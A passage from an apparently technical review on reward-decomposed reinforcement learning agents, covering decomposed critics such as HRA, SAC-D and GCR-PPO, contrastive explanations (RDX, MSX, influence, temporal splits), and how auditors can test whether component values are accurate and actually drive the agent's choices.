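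This leaves the components. Early in training, an update can change which action has the highest sum, and then each component has to estimate the consequences of a different policy. Suppose, however, that the best action in every state beats the runner-up by at least 1 point. Once every composite value is within 0.4 of its final value, the ranking of the best action can't change any more. From then on, a⁺ is always the action of the optimal policy π*, and the update becomes

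Q_c(s,a) ← r_c + γ Q_c(s′,π*(s′))

Each component now evaluates a fixed policy. Any error in the estimate for s′ enters the target multiplied by γ, which is below 1, so the errors shrink toward zero with repeated updates. Juozapaitis and colleagues outline this argument and state the theorem for agents that store their values in a table. drDQN has no such guarantee, and the evidence for it is its accuracy in experiments.

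Laroche and colleagues had already proved that the same rule leads to the best overall policy if every component's learner receives the full state. If the learner for fuel receives only the fuel gauge reading, for example, it can't predict the whole agent's next action, and the proof no longer applies. This limits one of the original attractions of decomposition, which was that each component could be learned from a small part of the state.

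The argument does not cover ties. If both prizes in the earlier example are worth 10, the agent has no reason to prefer either. The composite value of waiting is 9 in any case, but the component values could be 9 and 0, 0 and 9, or 4.5 and 4.5 if the agent picks at random. Each pair is correct for some optimal policy. During training, small errors may keep switching which prize has the higher estimate, so the component values may never settle.

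*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) works through a case with three objectives, where two tied actions have component values of (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1). If the agent breaks the tie at random, the action leading to this choice gets the average, (7, −3, −3), which matches neither outcome. This doesn't affect the agent's decisions if it adds the components, because all three lists sum to 1, but it does matter if the agent combines them non-linearly. The paper's example uses twice the first value minus the product of the other two. This gives 9 for each real outcome but 5 for the average, so the agent wrongly chooses an alternative worth 7.

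An audit of an ordinary weighted sum risks giving a wrong explanation. An auditor could report that the agent expects a moderate amount of two things when it will get all of one and none of the other. A fixed rule for breaking ties helps, but learned estimates are seldom exactly equal, so the rule should also cover actions whose values are very close. An auditor could detect the problem by retraining the agent a few times and checking whether the component values change while the composite value stays the same.

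### SAC-D, for continuous actions

When actions are continuous, the critic can use the actor's choice as the next action, a′, because the agent can't compare the summed component values of every possible action. MacGlashan and colleagues did this in SAC-D, which adds value decomposition to soft actor-critic (SAC).

Each training step starts with a batch of stored experience that contains component rewards instead of their total. The actor proposes a next action a′ for each new state. The critic has one output per component, plus one for SAC's entropy bonus. The paper's algorithm gives this bonus as γα log π(a′|s′), where α sets its size and π(a′|s′) is the actor's probability density for the action. The ordinary SAC target in the same paper subtracts this term. An implementation needs the minus sign, because the printed version would penalise variety in the actor's actions.

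SAC has two critic networks and uses the lower of their two estimates, because an actor trained to maximize a critic's estimate tends to choose actions that the critic overrates. SAC-D, which estimates each component of the value, compares the two networks' totals and takes all the components from the network with the lower total. Suppose the first network predicts 10 for progress and −6 for crashing, a total of 4, and the second predicts 7 and −2, a total of 5. SAC-D would use 10 and −6. Taking the lower estimate for each component separately would give 7 and −6, a total of 1, which is lower than either network's total.

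Each output then moves towards its own target, r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a′). Since the outputs share the network's inner layers, a change that improves one can make another worse. MacGlashan and colleagues tested conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) as a remedy. This method keeps each update close to the average of the components' gradients, but adjusts it to help the component that would improve least. In their experiments, it kept components with very large errors from dominating training by giving them less weight. Finally, the actor shifts towards actions with a higher composite value, and the older copies of the two critics move slightly towards the current ones.

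The researchers compared ordinary SAC with three decomposed versions on eight simulated control tasks, using ten training runs for each. The naive version, which took a separate minimum for each component and didn't use CAGrad, scored significantly lower than SAC. The full version, SAC-D with CAGrad, scored slightly higher than SAC overall and much higher on the two-legged walking task with obstacles, though its overall results varied more. Without CAGrad, SAC-D failed badly on the four-legged Ant task, where rare early endings caused large errors. When the researchers removed those endings, most of the gap to SAC disappeared. CAGrad slowed training on the walking task to 26 steps per second, compared with 142 for SAC-D without it.

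These results concern scores, so they give little evidence of how accurate the component values are. The values also still don't fully match the acting policy. SAC-D samples a′ from the actor's distribution, so its values, much like drSARSA's, include the effects of randomness that the evaluated agent no longer has.

### Decomposed critics in 2025 and 2026

Several newer systems combine decomposed critics with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an actor in small steps on its own recent behaviour. In PPO, the critic usually estimates the value of a state, V(s), rather than of each action. The algorithm then calculates an advantage, which is how much better the recorded action turned out than the critic predicted. A decomposed PPO critic predicts how much of each reward the agent will receive from the current state, but it does not estimate the value of an action the agent did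 not take. An auditor with a simulator could try that action for one step and estimate its value for each reward component c as r_c + γ V_c(s′), averaged over repeated trials.

In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) give the critic one head per reward term and calculate an advantage for each. They divide all the advantages by the same number, which preserves their relative sizes. Their method, GCR-PPO, then calculates the direction in which each term would change the actor. If the direction for a secondary term, such as an energy penalty, conflicts with that of a task term, the method removes the part that opposes the task. For example, if the task direction is (1, 0) and the energy direction is (−1, 1), the energy direction becomes (0, 1).

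GCR-PPO beat ordinary PPO on ten of 13 standard robot tasks, with an average gain of 4.6%, measured as the difference between the scores divided by their mean. A multi-head critic without this step gained 2.1% on the same tasks but lost 12% on two harder tasks with extra objectives, where GCR-PPO gained 41%. As with SAC-D, splitting the critic alone did not preserve performance on every task.

The correction makes the robot's choices harder to audit. The component values can still forecast the rewards the trained robot will collect, but the robot did not learn by maximising their plain sum. Munn and colleagues' robot may therefore favour an action with a lower composite value than an alternative, because training gave less weight to the energy penalty whenever it conflicted with the task.

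A change in scale can have an even larger effect. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) trains a legged robot with an arm, using separate critics for locomotion, manipulation and foot contacts, and normalises each critic's advantage before adding them. Suppose an action has a locomotion advantage of −5 and a contact advantage of +0.2, and the typical spreads of the two are 10 and 0.1. The raw sum is −4.8. After division by the spreads, the sum is −0.5 + 2 = +1.5, so training makes the action more likely. An auditor who added the raw values would wrongly conclude that training makes it less likely.

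*DriveZero* (2026), a driving system, avoids this by adding the advantages from its eight-channel critic before normalising the total. Part of its reward multiplies six measures of driving quality, so that a good score on one can't make up for a serious failure on another. A fixed rule divides this product among the channels according to how far each measure falls short. The channels add up, but each one's share reflects the rule as well as the driving.

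In other systems, an auditor needs to check the weights. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) uses a language model to choose rules that change the component weights during training. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) has one head for the task and one for grasping, and combines them with an adjustable weight when it updates the actor. It calls this critic HRA, but an actor-critic system can take the next action a′ from its actor, so the name alone doesn't show which policy the heads describe. The grasping reward is a potential-based shaping term, so if the shaping is exact, accurate values for that head can't help explain a choice between actions.

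Separate heads can help outside robotics too. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), image generators trained on three rewards did better on all three when the critic had a head for each reward than when it had a single shared head.

An auditor can relearn a finished agent's component values without changing its behaviour, by holding the acting policy fixed and using that policy's own next action as a′. This removes the mismatch caused by exploration, by SAC-D's random draws or by altered training signals. The data must include the alternative actions, each followed by the agent's normal behaviour, or the new values for those actions will be guesses. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the evaluation of a given policy by estimating how much of each component reward will arrive at each future step. For a lander,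 this could separate a fuel penalty expected in the next few steps from one expected only near the ground.

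## Explaining one action over another

Once the component values describe the acting policy, an auditor can compare two actions by subtracting one action's component values from the other's. Suppose a lander descending to the pad fires its main engine. The table gives invented component values, including their weights, for that action and two alternatives.

| Component | Fire main engine | Do nothing | Fire left engine |
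|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Crash | −2 | −5 | −12 |
| Tilt | 2 | 1 | −5 |
| Fuel | −7 | −3 | −3.5 |
| Distance | 12 | 14.5 | 14 |
| Composite | 15 | 11.5 | −1.5 |

To explain why a robot preferred one action to another, Lu and colleagues use the differences between the two actions' component values. For their robots' most basic explanations, they name only the component with the highest value for the chosen action. Here that would be distance, at 12, even though distance was a reason against firing the engine, since its value is even higher for doing nothing.

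### Differences and the shortest sufficient list

Juozapaitis and colleagues define the reward difference explanation (RDX) as the list of differences

Δ_c(s,a1,a2) = Q_c(s,a1) − Q_c(s,a2)

with one entry for each component c. Here a1 is the chosen action and a2 the alternative, so a positive entry is an advantage of the chosen action. Comparing the main engine with doing nothing gives:

speed +6, crash +3, tilt +1, fuel −4, distance −2.5

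The entries sum to 3.5, the difference between the composite values of 15 and 11.5. Firing slows the descent, lowers the risk of a crash and keeps the lander a little straighter, but it uses fuel and delays the approach to the pad.

Five numbers are easy to read, but some rewards have many more parts. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward has more than ten. To shorten the list, they propose the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which has a positive part, MSX+, and a negative part, MSX−.

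The calculation starts with the total disadvantage of the chosen action:

d = Σ |Δ_c| over all c with Δ_c < 0

For the lander, d = 4 + 2.5 = 6.5. MSX+ is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds d. A greedy procedure finds it by adding advantages from largest to smallest until the total exceeds d. Speed contributes 6, which is less than 6.5, and adding crash brings the total to 9, so MSX+ is {speed, crash}. The procedure always finds a smallest set because, at each step, no other set of the same size has a larger sum.

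The negative part shows why MSX+ could not be shorter. It uses the just-insufficient advantage, which is the sum of MSX+ without its smallest member:

v = Σ_{c in MSX+} Δ_c − min_{c in MSX+} Δ_c

Here v = 9 − 3 = 6. MSX− is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size exceeds v. Fuel alone is 4, and fuel and distance together are 6.5, so MSX− contains both. Speed and crash together outweigh all the disadvantages of firing, but speed alone would not.

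In this example the MSX leaves out only tilt, so it saves little. It saves more when a reward has many small terms.

Code for this should handle two special cases. The first is when the chosen action is better on every component. Juozapaitis and colleagues describe both MSX+ and MSX− as empty in this case, but their formula would still select one advantage, because an empty set's sum of 0 does not exceed a total disadvantage of 0. The second is when no set of disadvantages exceeds v, so MSX− does not exist. For example, with differences of +6, +3 and −6, v and the total disadvantage are both 6.

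The idea comes from earlier work on planning by Khan, Poupart and Black. Their version assumes that every reason left out of the explanation has its worst possible value, which makes explanations longer. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the values the agent predicted, because its preference depends on them. According to Saulières, six later works combine component values, RDX or MSX with other kinds of explanation.

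### Removing one component at a time

MSX+ does not necessarily list the components on which the choice depended. An auditor can test whether the choice depended on a component by removing it from every action's composite value and seeing which action then ranks first. In the table, the gap is the composite value of firing the main engine minus that of doing nothing.

| Component removed | Its difference | In the MSX | Remaining gap | Choice |
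|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | +3.5 | Fire main engine |
| Speed | +6 | Yes | −2.5 | Do nothing |
| Crash | +3 | Yes | +0.5 | Fire main engine |
| Tilt | +1 | No | +2.5 | Fire main engine |
| Fuel | −4 | Yes | +7.5 | Fire main engine |
| Distance | −2.5 | Yes | +6 | Fire main engine |

Speed is the only component whose removal would change the agent's choice. Crash belongs to MSX+, but the lander would fire the engine without it, because speed and tilt add up to 7, which also exceeds 6.5. {speed, tilt} is therefore just as small a sufficient set as {speed, crash}, and crash is included only because Juozapaitis and colleagues break ties in favour of the larger sum. MSX− proves that {speed, crash} needs both members to be sufficient, which doesn't mean that the agent's choice depends on both.

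*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes the NESS test, a legal test for causes that goes back to Hart and Honoré and was worked out in detail by Wright. An event passes if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. For example, if lightning strikes a forest while an arsonist drops a match, and either would have started the fire, both count as causes, even though the fire would still have happened if only one had occurred. The crash and tilt components both pass this test, although the MSX lists only crash.

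There is a good case for putting the decisive component first in an audit report. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which reviews research on how people explain things, describes an argument by Lipton for preferring necessary causes. Suppose a beetle grows unusually long wings if it lives at certain temperatures and has either of two mutations. The temperature better explains why it differs from a normal beetle, because the long wings require that temperature but could come from either mutation. In the lander's choice, speed corresponds to the temperature, and crash and tilt correspond to the mutations.

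Removing components one at a time can also make them look less important than they are. Removing either crash or tilt alone doesn't change the lander's action, but removing both brings the gap to −0.5, and the lander does nothing. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) distinguishes sufficient from necessary reasons for a decision of this form. For the lander, the sufficient reasons are {speed, crash} and {speed, tilt}, and the necessary reasons are {speed} and {crash, tilt}.

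*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines a factor's degree of responsibility in a way that credits joint effects. The score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the factor, or 0 if no necessary explanation contains it. If necessary explanations are the minimal groups of components whose removal changes the lander's choice, speed scores 1, crash and tilt score ½ each, and fuel and distance score 0. The paper approximates the score because calculating it exactly is intractable in general. With only five components, however, there are just 31 combinations to try.

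Fuel still matters despite its score of 0. Removing the fuel penalty would only make firing more attractive, but raising its weight by more than 87.5% would reverse the choice, as would cutting the speed weight to less than about 42% of its present level. An auditor can see how close the decision was from these break-even weights, but not from the MSX or the degree of responsibility.

The component values are estimates, and with crash removed, the lander still fires by a margin of only 0.5. A small error in the other four differences could therefore make crash decisive. Removing a component also only reweights the old values, so an agent retrained without it might act differently.

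### Choosing the alternative

All of these answers depend on the comparison with doing nothing. Compared with firing the left engine, the differences are:

speed +5, crash +10, tilt +7, fuel −3.5, distance −2

The total disadvantage is 5.5, and the crash component alone outweighs it, so MSX+ is {crash}. No single component is decisive, because the main engine still leads the left engine by 6.5 without crash. The same action in the same state therefore has two explanations. The lander fired the main engine instead of doing nothing mainly to slow down, and it chose the main engine over the left one mainly to avoid a crash.

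Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) uses the agent's second-best action as the default foil. Amitai et al. regard it as the most likely alternative and often the most informative one for non-experts. Their method can also use the worst action or one the user selects.

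For the lander, the second-best action is doing nothing. Comparing with the second-best action by default is less helpful if the two best actions are almost the same, such as two slightly different steering angles, or if the reader has another action in mind. Amitai and colleagues describe a foil as something the user might have expected to happen. An auditor who wants to know why a car didn't brake should compare its action with braking, even if braking ranked fourth.

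An RDX also assumes that the agent takes the alternative action for one step and then returns to its usual policy, so it can show why the agent didn't coast for one step, but not why it didn't coast all the way down. *TalkToAgent* simulates longer alternatives. A user can ask it to hold a pump at a fixed voltage for 200 seconds (ten time steps) or to make the agent's behaviour more conservative. It can also write and run a different control policy.

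In one example, the agent for the four-tank plant let the first tank's water level move away from its target before correcting it. *TalkToAgent* simulated the opposite pump behaviour, which removed the initial error in the first tank but worsened the same kind of error in the second and made overall control worse. To explain a choice between two such courses of action, an auditor would add up each component reward along both simulated paths.

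The choice of alternative action matters even more if the composite value isn't a weighted sum. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) train an agent to predict named features of the future, such as fuel use or change in altitude. A second network combines these predictions into a Q-value, possibly nonlinearly. To explain a preference, they move gradually from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the chosen one, averaging the Q-value's slope with respect to each feature along the way. They then multiply each feature's average slope by the difference between its predictions for the two actions. The resulting contributions add up to the total difference in Q-value.

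Suppose the second network multiplies two predictions, x and y. The chosen action has x = 4 and y = 5, for a Q-value of 20, and an alternative has x = 2 and y = 3, for a Q-value of 6. Along the straight path from the alternative to the chosen action, the average slope is 4 for x and 3 for y. Each prediction differs by 2, so x contributes 4 × 2 = 8 and y contributes 3 × 2 = 6, which add up to the difference of 14 between the Q-values. If the alternative had x = 4 and y = 1, the average slope for y would be 4. The effect of one unit of y therefore depends on the alternative, whereas in a weighted sum it would be the same in every comparison.

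Lin and colleagues apply the MSX to these contributions instead of the RDX entries. Leaving out a component is less straightforward in a product of x and y, because an auditor can't remove y without also affecting x.

### Influence when actions are continuous

For an action such as engine thrust, which can take any value between 0 and 100%, an auditor can choose two settings and calculate an RDX from the critic's estimates, but MacGlashan and colleagues consider their influence measure easier to use for continuous actions. The ideal version of influence compares the actions of two optimal policies, one for the full reward and one for the reward without component i:

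I*_i(s) = ‖ π*(s) − π*_¬i(s) ‖

The double bars stand for the distance between the two actions, and ¬i means "without component i". Calculating this would require training another agent for every component, so MacGlashan and colleagues make two approximations. They first keep the learned component values and measure how far the highest-valued action moves when they remove one component:

‖ argmax_a Q(s,a) − argmax_a Q_¬i(s,a) ‖

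They then replace the search for the best action with one small step uphill from the agent's actual action ā. Both steps start from ā, so it cancels, which leaves

I_i(s) = λ ‖ ∇Q(s,ā) − ∇Q_¬i(s,ā) ‖

where λ is the size of the step. The gradient ∇Q gives the direction in which a change of action raises the value fastest, and its length gives the steepness of the rise. Because the composite value is a weighted sum, Q_¬i equals Q − w_i Q_i, and the formula reduces to

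I_i(s) = λ |w_i| ‖ ∇Q_i(s,ā) ‖

A component's influence is how steeply its weighted value changes at the chosen action. Dividing this by the sum of all the components' influences gives its fractional influence.

A large component can have almost no influence on the agent's choice. Suppose that raising the thrust from 40% to 50% changes the value of staying upright from 50 to 50.1 and the value of fuel from −4 to −6. Staying upright makes up most of the composite value, but its value is nearly the same at either setting. If both values change at a steady rate and there are no other components, fuel has about 95% of the influence.

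MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate influence with a diagram of three components, one of which is large but nearly uniform. They explain the low influence of another by saying that a stronger component outweighs it. That explanation works for the version of influence that compares best actions. Under the gradient formula, the strength of the other components matters only because it affects which action the agent chooses. A component has low influence only if its own value is nearly flat at that action.

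The gradient version runs into trouble when two components pull in opposite directions. At the best action, if it isn't at the limit of what the agent can do, the composite value has a slope of zero. With two components, this means

w_1 ∇Q_1 = −w_2 ∇Q_2

and the two influences are equal however one-sided the compromise is. For example, suppose a car chooses its speed a in metres per second, with a progress value of −9(a − 10)² and a safety value of −(a − 2)². The composite value is highest at 9.2, close to the speed that progress alone would favour. At 9.2, the slopes are +14.4 for progress and −14.4 for safety, so each has half the influence.

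The earlier approximation does distinguish between safety and progress. Removing safety would raise the best speed by 0.8, from 9.2 to 10, while removing progress would lower it by 7.2, to 2. By that measure, progress has 90% of the influence. When an action has only a few dimensions, an auditor can feasibly search for the new best action, which avoids the problem.

With more than two components, their influences at such an optimum can differ, but none can exceed half the total, because the others must balance it. A fractional influence above one half therefore shows that the action is at the limit of its allowed range or that the policy has not settled on the action the critic rates highest.

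MacGlashan and colleagues track each component's influence during one run of the two-legged walking robot on an obstacle course. The forward-progress component dominates the falling component except at two points. At the first, the robot is in danger of falling into a pit, and forward progress dominates again once the robot steadies itself. After the second, the robot can no longer move forward. They interpret the falling component's dominance there to mean that the robot prefers standing to falling when it can't advance. They suggest that the agent may need to explore more during training if it is possible to get past the obstacle.

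The timing of the two changes makes this reading plausible. But influence has no sign, so it shows that the falling value was sensitive to the robot's movements, but not which movements would raise it. An RDX comparing the chosen action with an attempted step would directly test the claim about standing. MacGlashan and colleagues also average influence over many states to study how an agent changes during training. This would be harder with RDXs because each one needs its own alternative action.

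### When each reward is expected

A component value sums rewards over many future steps, so it can hide a preference that depends on timing. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can go up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.26 for going up and 3.52 for going down.

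Splitting these values by objective gives an RDX of +3.52 for coins and −3.26 for treasure, as if the drone liked coins better. The split by time shows something else:

| Steps from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |

Without the discount, both routes are worth 4 points. The drone goes down only because three of the coins come earlier than the treasure. If its designers wanted it to go for the treasure, they could raise the treasure's reward, but they could not tell from the component totals alone that the discount factor caused the choice.

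To learn such values, Towers and colleagues give the network one output for each of the next N rewards and one for everything later. The target for the first output is the reward just received. The target for each later output is the next state's output one place earlier, multiplied by the discount factor, and the last output's target also includes everything beyond the horizon. Training only the sum of the outputs did not work; the same total can be divided among them in many ways. For long tasks, one output can cover several steps.

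Atari game-playing agents retrained in this way scored about as well as the originals. Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second compared with 274. The explanations describe the retrained agents, so an auditor who wanted to explain an original agent would have to check that it makes the same choices as its retrained version.

A comparison of firing with doing nothing in Seaquest shows how little a single-step alternative can change. The expected rewards differed in two places, with one spike in each direction, and then became the same again. If the submarine doesn't fire now, it will probably fire a moment later and collect the same reward. The Q-values would show a small preference for firing, which a reader could mistake for a small chance of missing the target.

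*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* applies its split by time and objective to a taxi that must collect and deliver a passenger before running out of fuel, and that sometimes gets stuck in traffic. In one state, the taxi chooses to drive south. It will then most likely pick up the passenger at step 2 and deliver them at step 7, but it has about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. If it goes east instead, it refuels first and takes longer.

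The risks of running out of fuel are similar on the two routes but occur one step apart. They nearly cancel in the total difference, so an RDX would make fuel failure look unimportant, even though each route carries a large expected penalty for it. The taxi prefers south mainly because that route avoids refuelling and a longer drive.

The taxi problem is small enough for the researchers to calculate the true probabilities and compare them with the learned ones. The mean squared errors were below 0.001 for every type of event, but some individual errors were much larger. For the probability of a delivery at a given step, the largest error was about 0.12 for actions the taxi chose and 0.44 for actions it rejected. For the probability of a move, the largest errors were 0.28 and 0.78. An explanation that depends on when one reward arrives after a rejected action therefore needs checking, for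 example by simulating that action many times.

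## Testing whether the explanation is true of the agent

An auditor can calculate an RDX correctly and still give a false account of the agent. This can happen in three ways, and each needs its own test. The component values may be poor forecasts. They may be good forecasts that the agent didn't use to choose the action. Or the agent might have taken the same action even without the objective highlighted in the explanation.

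### Are the estimates accurate?

The accuracy test is simple if the auditor has a simulator that can return to a saved state. From that state, the auditor takes one of the two actions, lets the acting policy continue with exploration switched off, and records every component reward. The discounted sum of each component's rewards is one sample of its true value. After many runs with both actions, the auditor can compare the average difference in each component with the corresponding entry in the RDX.

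Rare events largely determine how many runs this takes. Suppose an action leads to a crash 3% of the time. Ignoring the discount, each run gives a crash reward of −100 or 0, with an average of −3 and a standard deviation of about 17. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes about 1,160 runs. Using the same random events for both actions, such as the same gusts of wind, usually makes the estimated difference between them less noisy.

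MacGlashan and colleagues used a simpler test, comparing each component's predictions with the rewards their lander went on to receive. The two mostly matched, but the landing prediction stayed flat at the end of a flight. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing reward, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait. The network therefore made the same prediction whether the reward was 25 steps away, when it is worth about 78 points, or about to arrive, when it is worth 100.

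They added an observation that measures how long the lander has been still. They trained two new value models on 2,000 recorded flights, one with the extra observation and one without, and tested both on the last 25 steps of 200 flights that landed. The extra observation reduced the root-mean-square error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.52 to almost 1. The composite value would have contained the same error, but it would not have shown which objective the error belonged to.

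Testing only on successful flights does little harm so late in a flight, when landing is nearly certain. Earlier, it would make a correct forecast look too pessimistic. If 80% of flights from some state land, the correct undiscounted value is 80, but every flight in the test would return 100.

Comparing predictions with outcomes along the agent's own path also doesn't test its value estimate for the action it rejected, which is likely to be less accurate. Juozapaitis and colleagues lowered their agents' exploration rate from 90% to 10% and then kept it there. With four actions, an agent exploring at 10% takes its preferred action 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. After 1,000 visits to a state at that rate, it has tried each alternative only about 25 times. If an alternative leads to a crash 3% of the time, there is a 47% chance that none of those 25 tries ended in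 a crash. The rejected action may also lead to states the agent seldom visits, where its value estimates are less reliable too. A neural network can partly compensate by generalising from similar states, but an auditor can't assume that it has.

### Errors that cancel

The parts of a composite value can be wrong even when the composite is correct. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small real example. Its agent moves on a four-by-four grid and receives a reward of 2 for reaching a treasure and −2 for landing on a monster. One of the paper's networks had to predict the two rewards separately but learned only from their total. The table gives its predictions for a state in which the treasure is on the agent's right and the monster is on its left.

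| Move | Treasure | Monster | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.288 | −0.290 | 1.998 |
| Left | 0.287 | −2.189 | −1.902 |
| Up | 0.312 | −0.295 | 0.017 |
| Down | 0.280 | −0.262 | 0.018 |

For a move to the right, the correct values are 2 for the treasure and 0 for the monster. The treasure prediction is 0.288 too high and the monster prediction is 0.290 too low, so their sum is only 0.002 too low. These errors have little effect on comparisons between actions because they are nearly the same for every action.

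Errors that differ between actions are more serious. Suppose an RDX for a walking robot shows +9 for progress and −6 for energy, while simulation gives +4 and −1. The composite difference is 3 either way. According to the explanation, the robot uses much more energy to gain speed, but it actually gains a little speed and uses almost no extra energy.

Errors in the component values often cancel out when one event affects several objectives. When MacGlashan and colleagues' four-legged robot ended an episode early, it lost all future progress rewards but also avoided all future movement penalties. Failing to predict the ending therefore made the estimated progress value too high and the estimated movement value too low. An agent can score well on the task despite such errors, so an auditor has to test each component separately.

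### Penalties with positive values

An auditor can find some errors without running the simulator, because a component's reward limits its possible values. In Lunar Lander, an accurate crash value must lie between −100 and 0, and an accurate landing value between 0 and 100. The main engine's penalty is at most 0.30 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99, an accurate main engine value must lie between −0.30 / (1 − 0.99) = −30 and 0.

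Juozapaitis and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to find the huge positive penalty values in their HRA agent, and traced them to the Adam optimiser. They doubt that anyone would have noticed the fault without separate component values.

But the limits have to follow the exact definition of the reward. Even the speed component can correctly be positive, because in the standard simulator a lander earns a positive speed reward when it slows down. Without a discount, these rewards add up to 100 times the total drop in speed, which is at most 100 times the current speed, and discounting can't raise that limit. So a large positive speed value is an obvious error if the lander is hovering, but it may be correct if it is falling fast.

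MacGlashan and colleagues observed a milder fault in the crash component, where a positive value is always wrong. Once their agent had learned to land, its crash predictions drifted above and below 0. The problem was worst when the agent's memory held only 20,000 past steps instead of a million, perhaps because few crashes remained in it. They corrected the predictions in two ways. They capped the training target at zero,

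y_crash = min( 0, r_crash + γ Q_crash(s′,a′) )

and they added a training penalty of half the predicted value whenever that value was positive. Crash predictions then stayed negative, and the agent learned its task equally well.

The constraint makes the values easier to interpret, but it can also conceal a fault. If the true crash value is −5 and an unconstrained network would predict +2, a constrained prediction near 0 is closer to the truth but no longer looks suspicious. Developers who use a constraint can still look for such faults by recording how often it takes effect.

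### Did the estimates produce the decision?

If an agent takes the action with the highest sum of component values, an auditor can confirm the link between the values and the action by recalculating the sums for recorded states and comparing the highest-scoring action with the one taken. A mismatch means that something else affected the choice, such as exploration, a tie-breaking rule, a safety filter or a different set of weights. The auditor must use the network that acted, not a retrained copy.

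In actor-critic methods, the connection between value estimates and actions is less direct, because the critic affects the actor only during training. How strongly it does so depends on the algorithm. In SAC-D, the actor learns directly from the composite value. In PPO, it learns from recorded rewards, and the critic mainly supplies a baseline for judging them. MacGlashan and colleagues note that component values are less closely linked to decisions in methods that improve the policy using actual returns.

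The actor and critic may also respond to different information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the actor needs features that help it choose actions, while the critic needs features that help it predict returns. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To choose correctly, the actor only has to recognise whether the current part is defective, but the critic's forecast also depends on how many parts are left.

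Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on games with randomly generated levels. In some agents the actor and critic shared most of a network, and in others they had separate networks. Separating the networks increased the critic's information about which training level it was in by 35% and reduced the actor's by 20%. The critic's information linking one moment to the next rose by 324%, while the actor's fell by 96%. A critic head might therefore accurately predict a crash from a cue that the actor doesn't use, in which case the prediction would not explain why the actor swerved.

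Garcin and colleagues also found that a separate critic tends to push the policy toward behaviour that makes the critic's learning easier. Some training objectives improved the critic's predictions but could prevent the actor from reaching the best policy. This effect doesn't appear in any component value, even if all are accurate.

If a policy was trained without a critic, as with GRPO, component values fitted afterwards can correctly predict the rewards it will collect, but they can't have guided its training.

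It may seem that close agreement between the fitted values and the policy's choices would reveal what the policy was pursuing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show why this inference fails. They consider a policy that is optimal for some reward plus an entropy bonus of weight λ. Such a policy has the form

π(a|s) = exp( [Q(s,a) − V(s)] / λ )

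where V(s) is the value of the state. They prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and for any choice of V, there is a reward function that produces both.

For example, suppose λ = 1 and a robot turns left 73% of the time and right 27% of the time. Under the formula, turning left must be worth 1 point more than turning right. That point could come from an immediate reward for the turn or from better rewards further along the left-hand road. The two rewards produce the same policy but need different explanations. Knowing the actual training reward rules out many alternatives, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy became optimal for that reward.

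### Measuring agreement between values and choices

For a policy with a critic or with fitted values, an auditor can measure how often the action with the highest composite value is the one the policy takes. *ReShap* (2026) uses a score of this kind to compare an interpretable copy of a policy with the original. Applied to component values, it becomes

F = (1/|S|) Σ_s 1[ argmax_a Q(s,a) = π(s) ]

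Here S is the set of tested states, and 1[ ] equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't.

This percentage needs a baseline. If a lander does nothing in 70% of states, a rule that always predicts "do nothing" scores 70%. The score also counts near-ties and emergencies equally. Lu and colleagues choose states to explain by looking for critical states, in which the best action's value is far above the second-best action's. An auditor could report agreement for those states separately.

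An explanation that matches the agent in ordinary conditions may not match it in unusual ones. *xSRL* (2024) explains an agent with a graph of its behaviour and scores the graph's actions separately from its estimates of task and risk values. For an agent trained with SAC, the score for actions was 63.4% in a stable environment and 42.8% under attack. Separate scores are useful because an explanation can predict values well and actions badly, or the reverse.

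For agents trained with an entropy bonus, Cao and colleagues' formula offers a finer test. Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking the logarithm gives

Q(s,a1) − Q(s,a2) = λ log[ π(a1|s) / π(a2|s) ]

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the critic's value for the chosen action is 1 point higher than for an alternative. The policy's probability density should then be e², or about 7.4, times as high at the chosen action. If it is only twice as high, the policy behaves as if the gap were about 0.35 points. Some mismatch is normal in SAC, because the actor's bell-shaped distribution can't reproduce every pattern of values.

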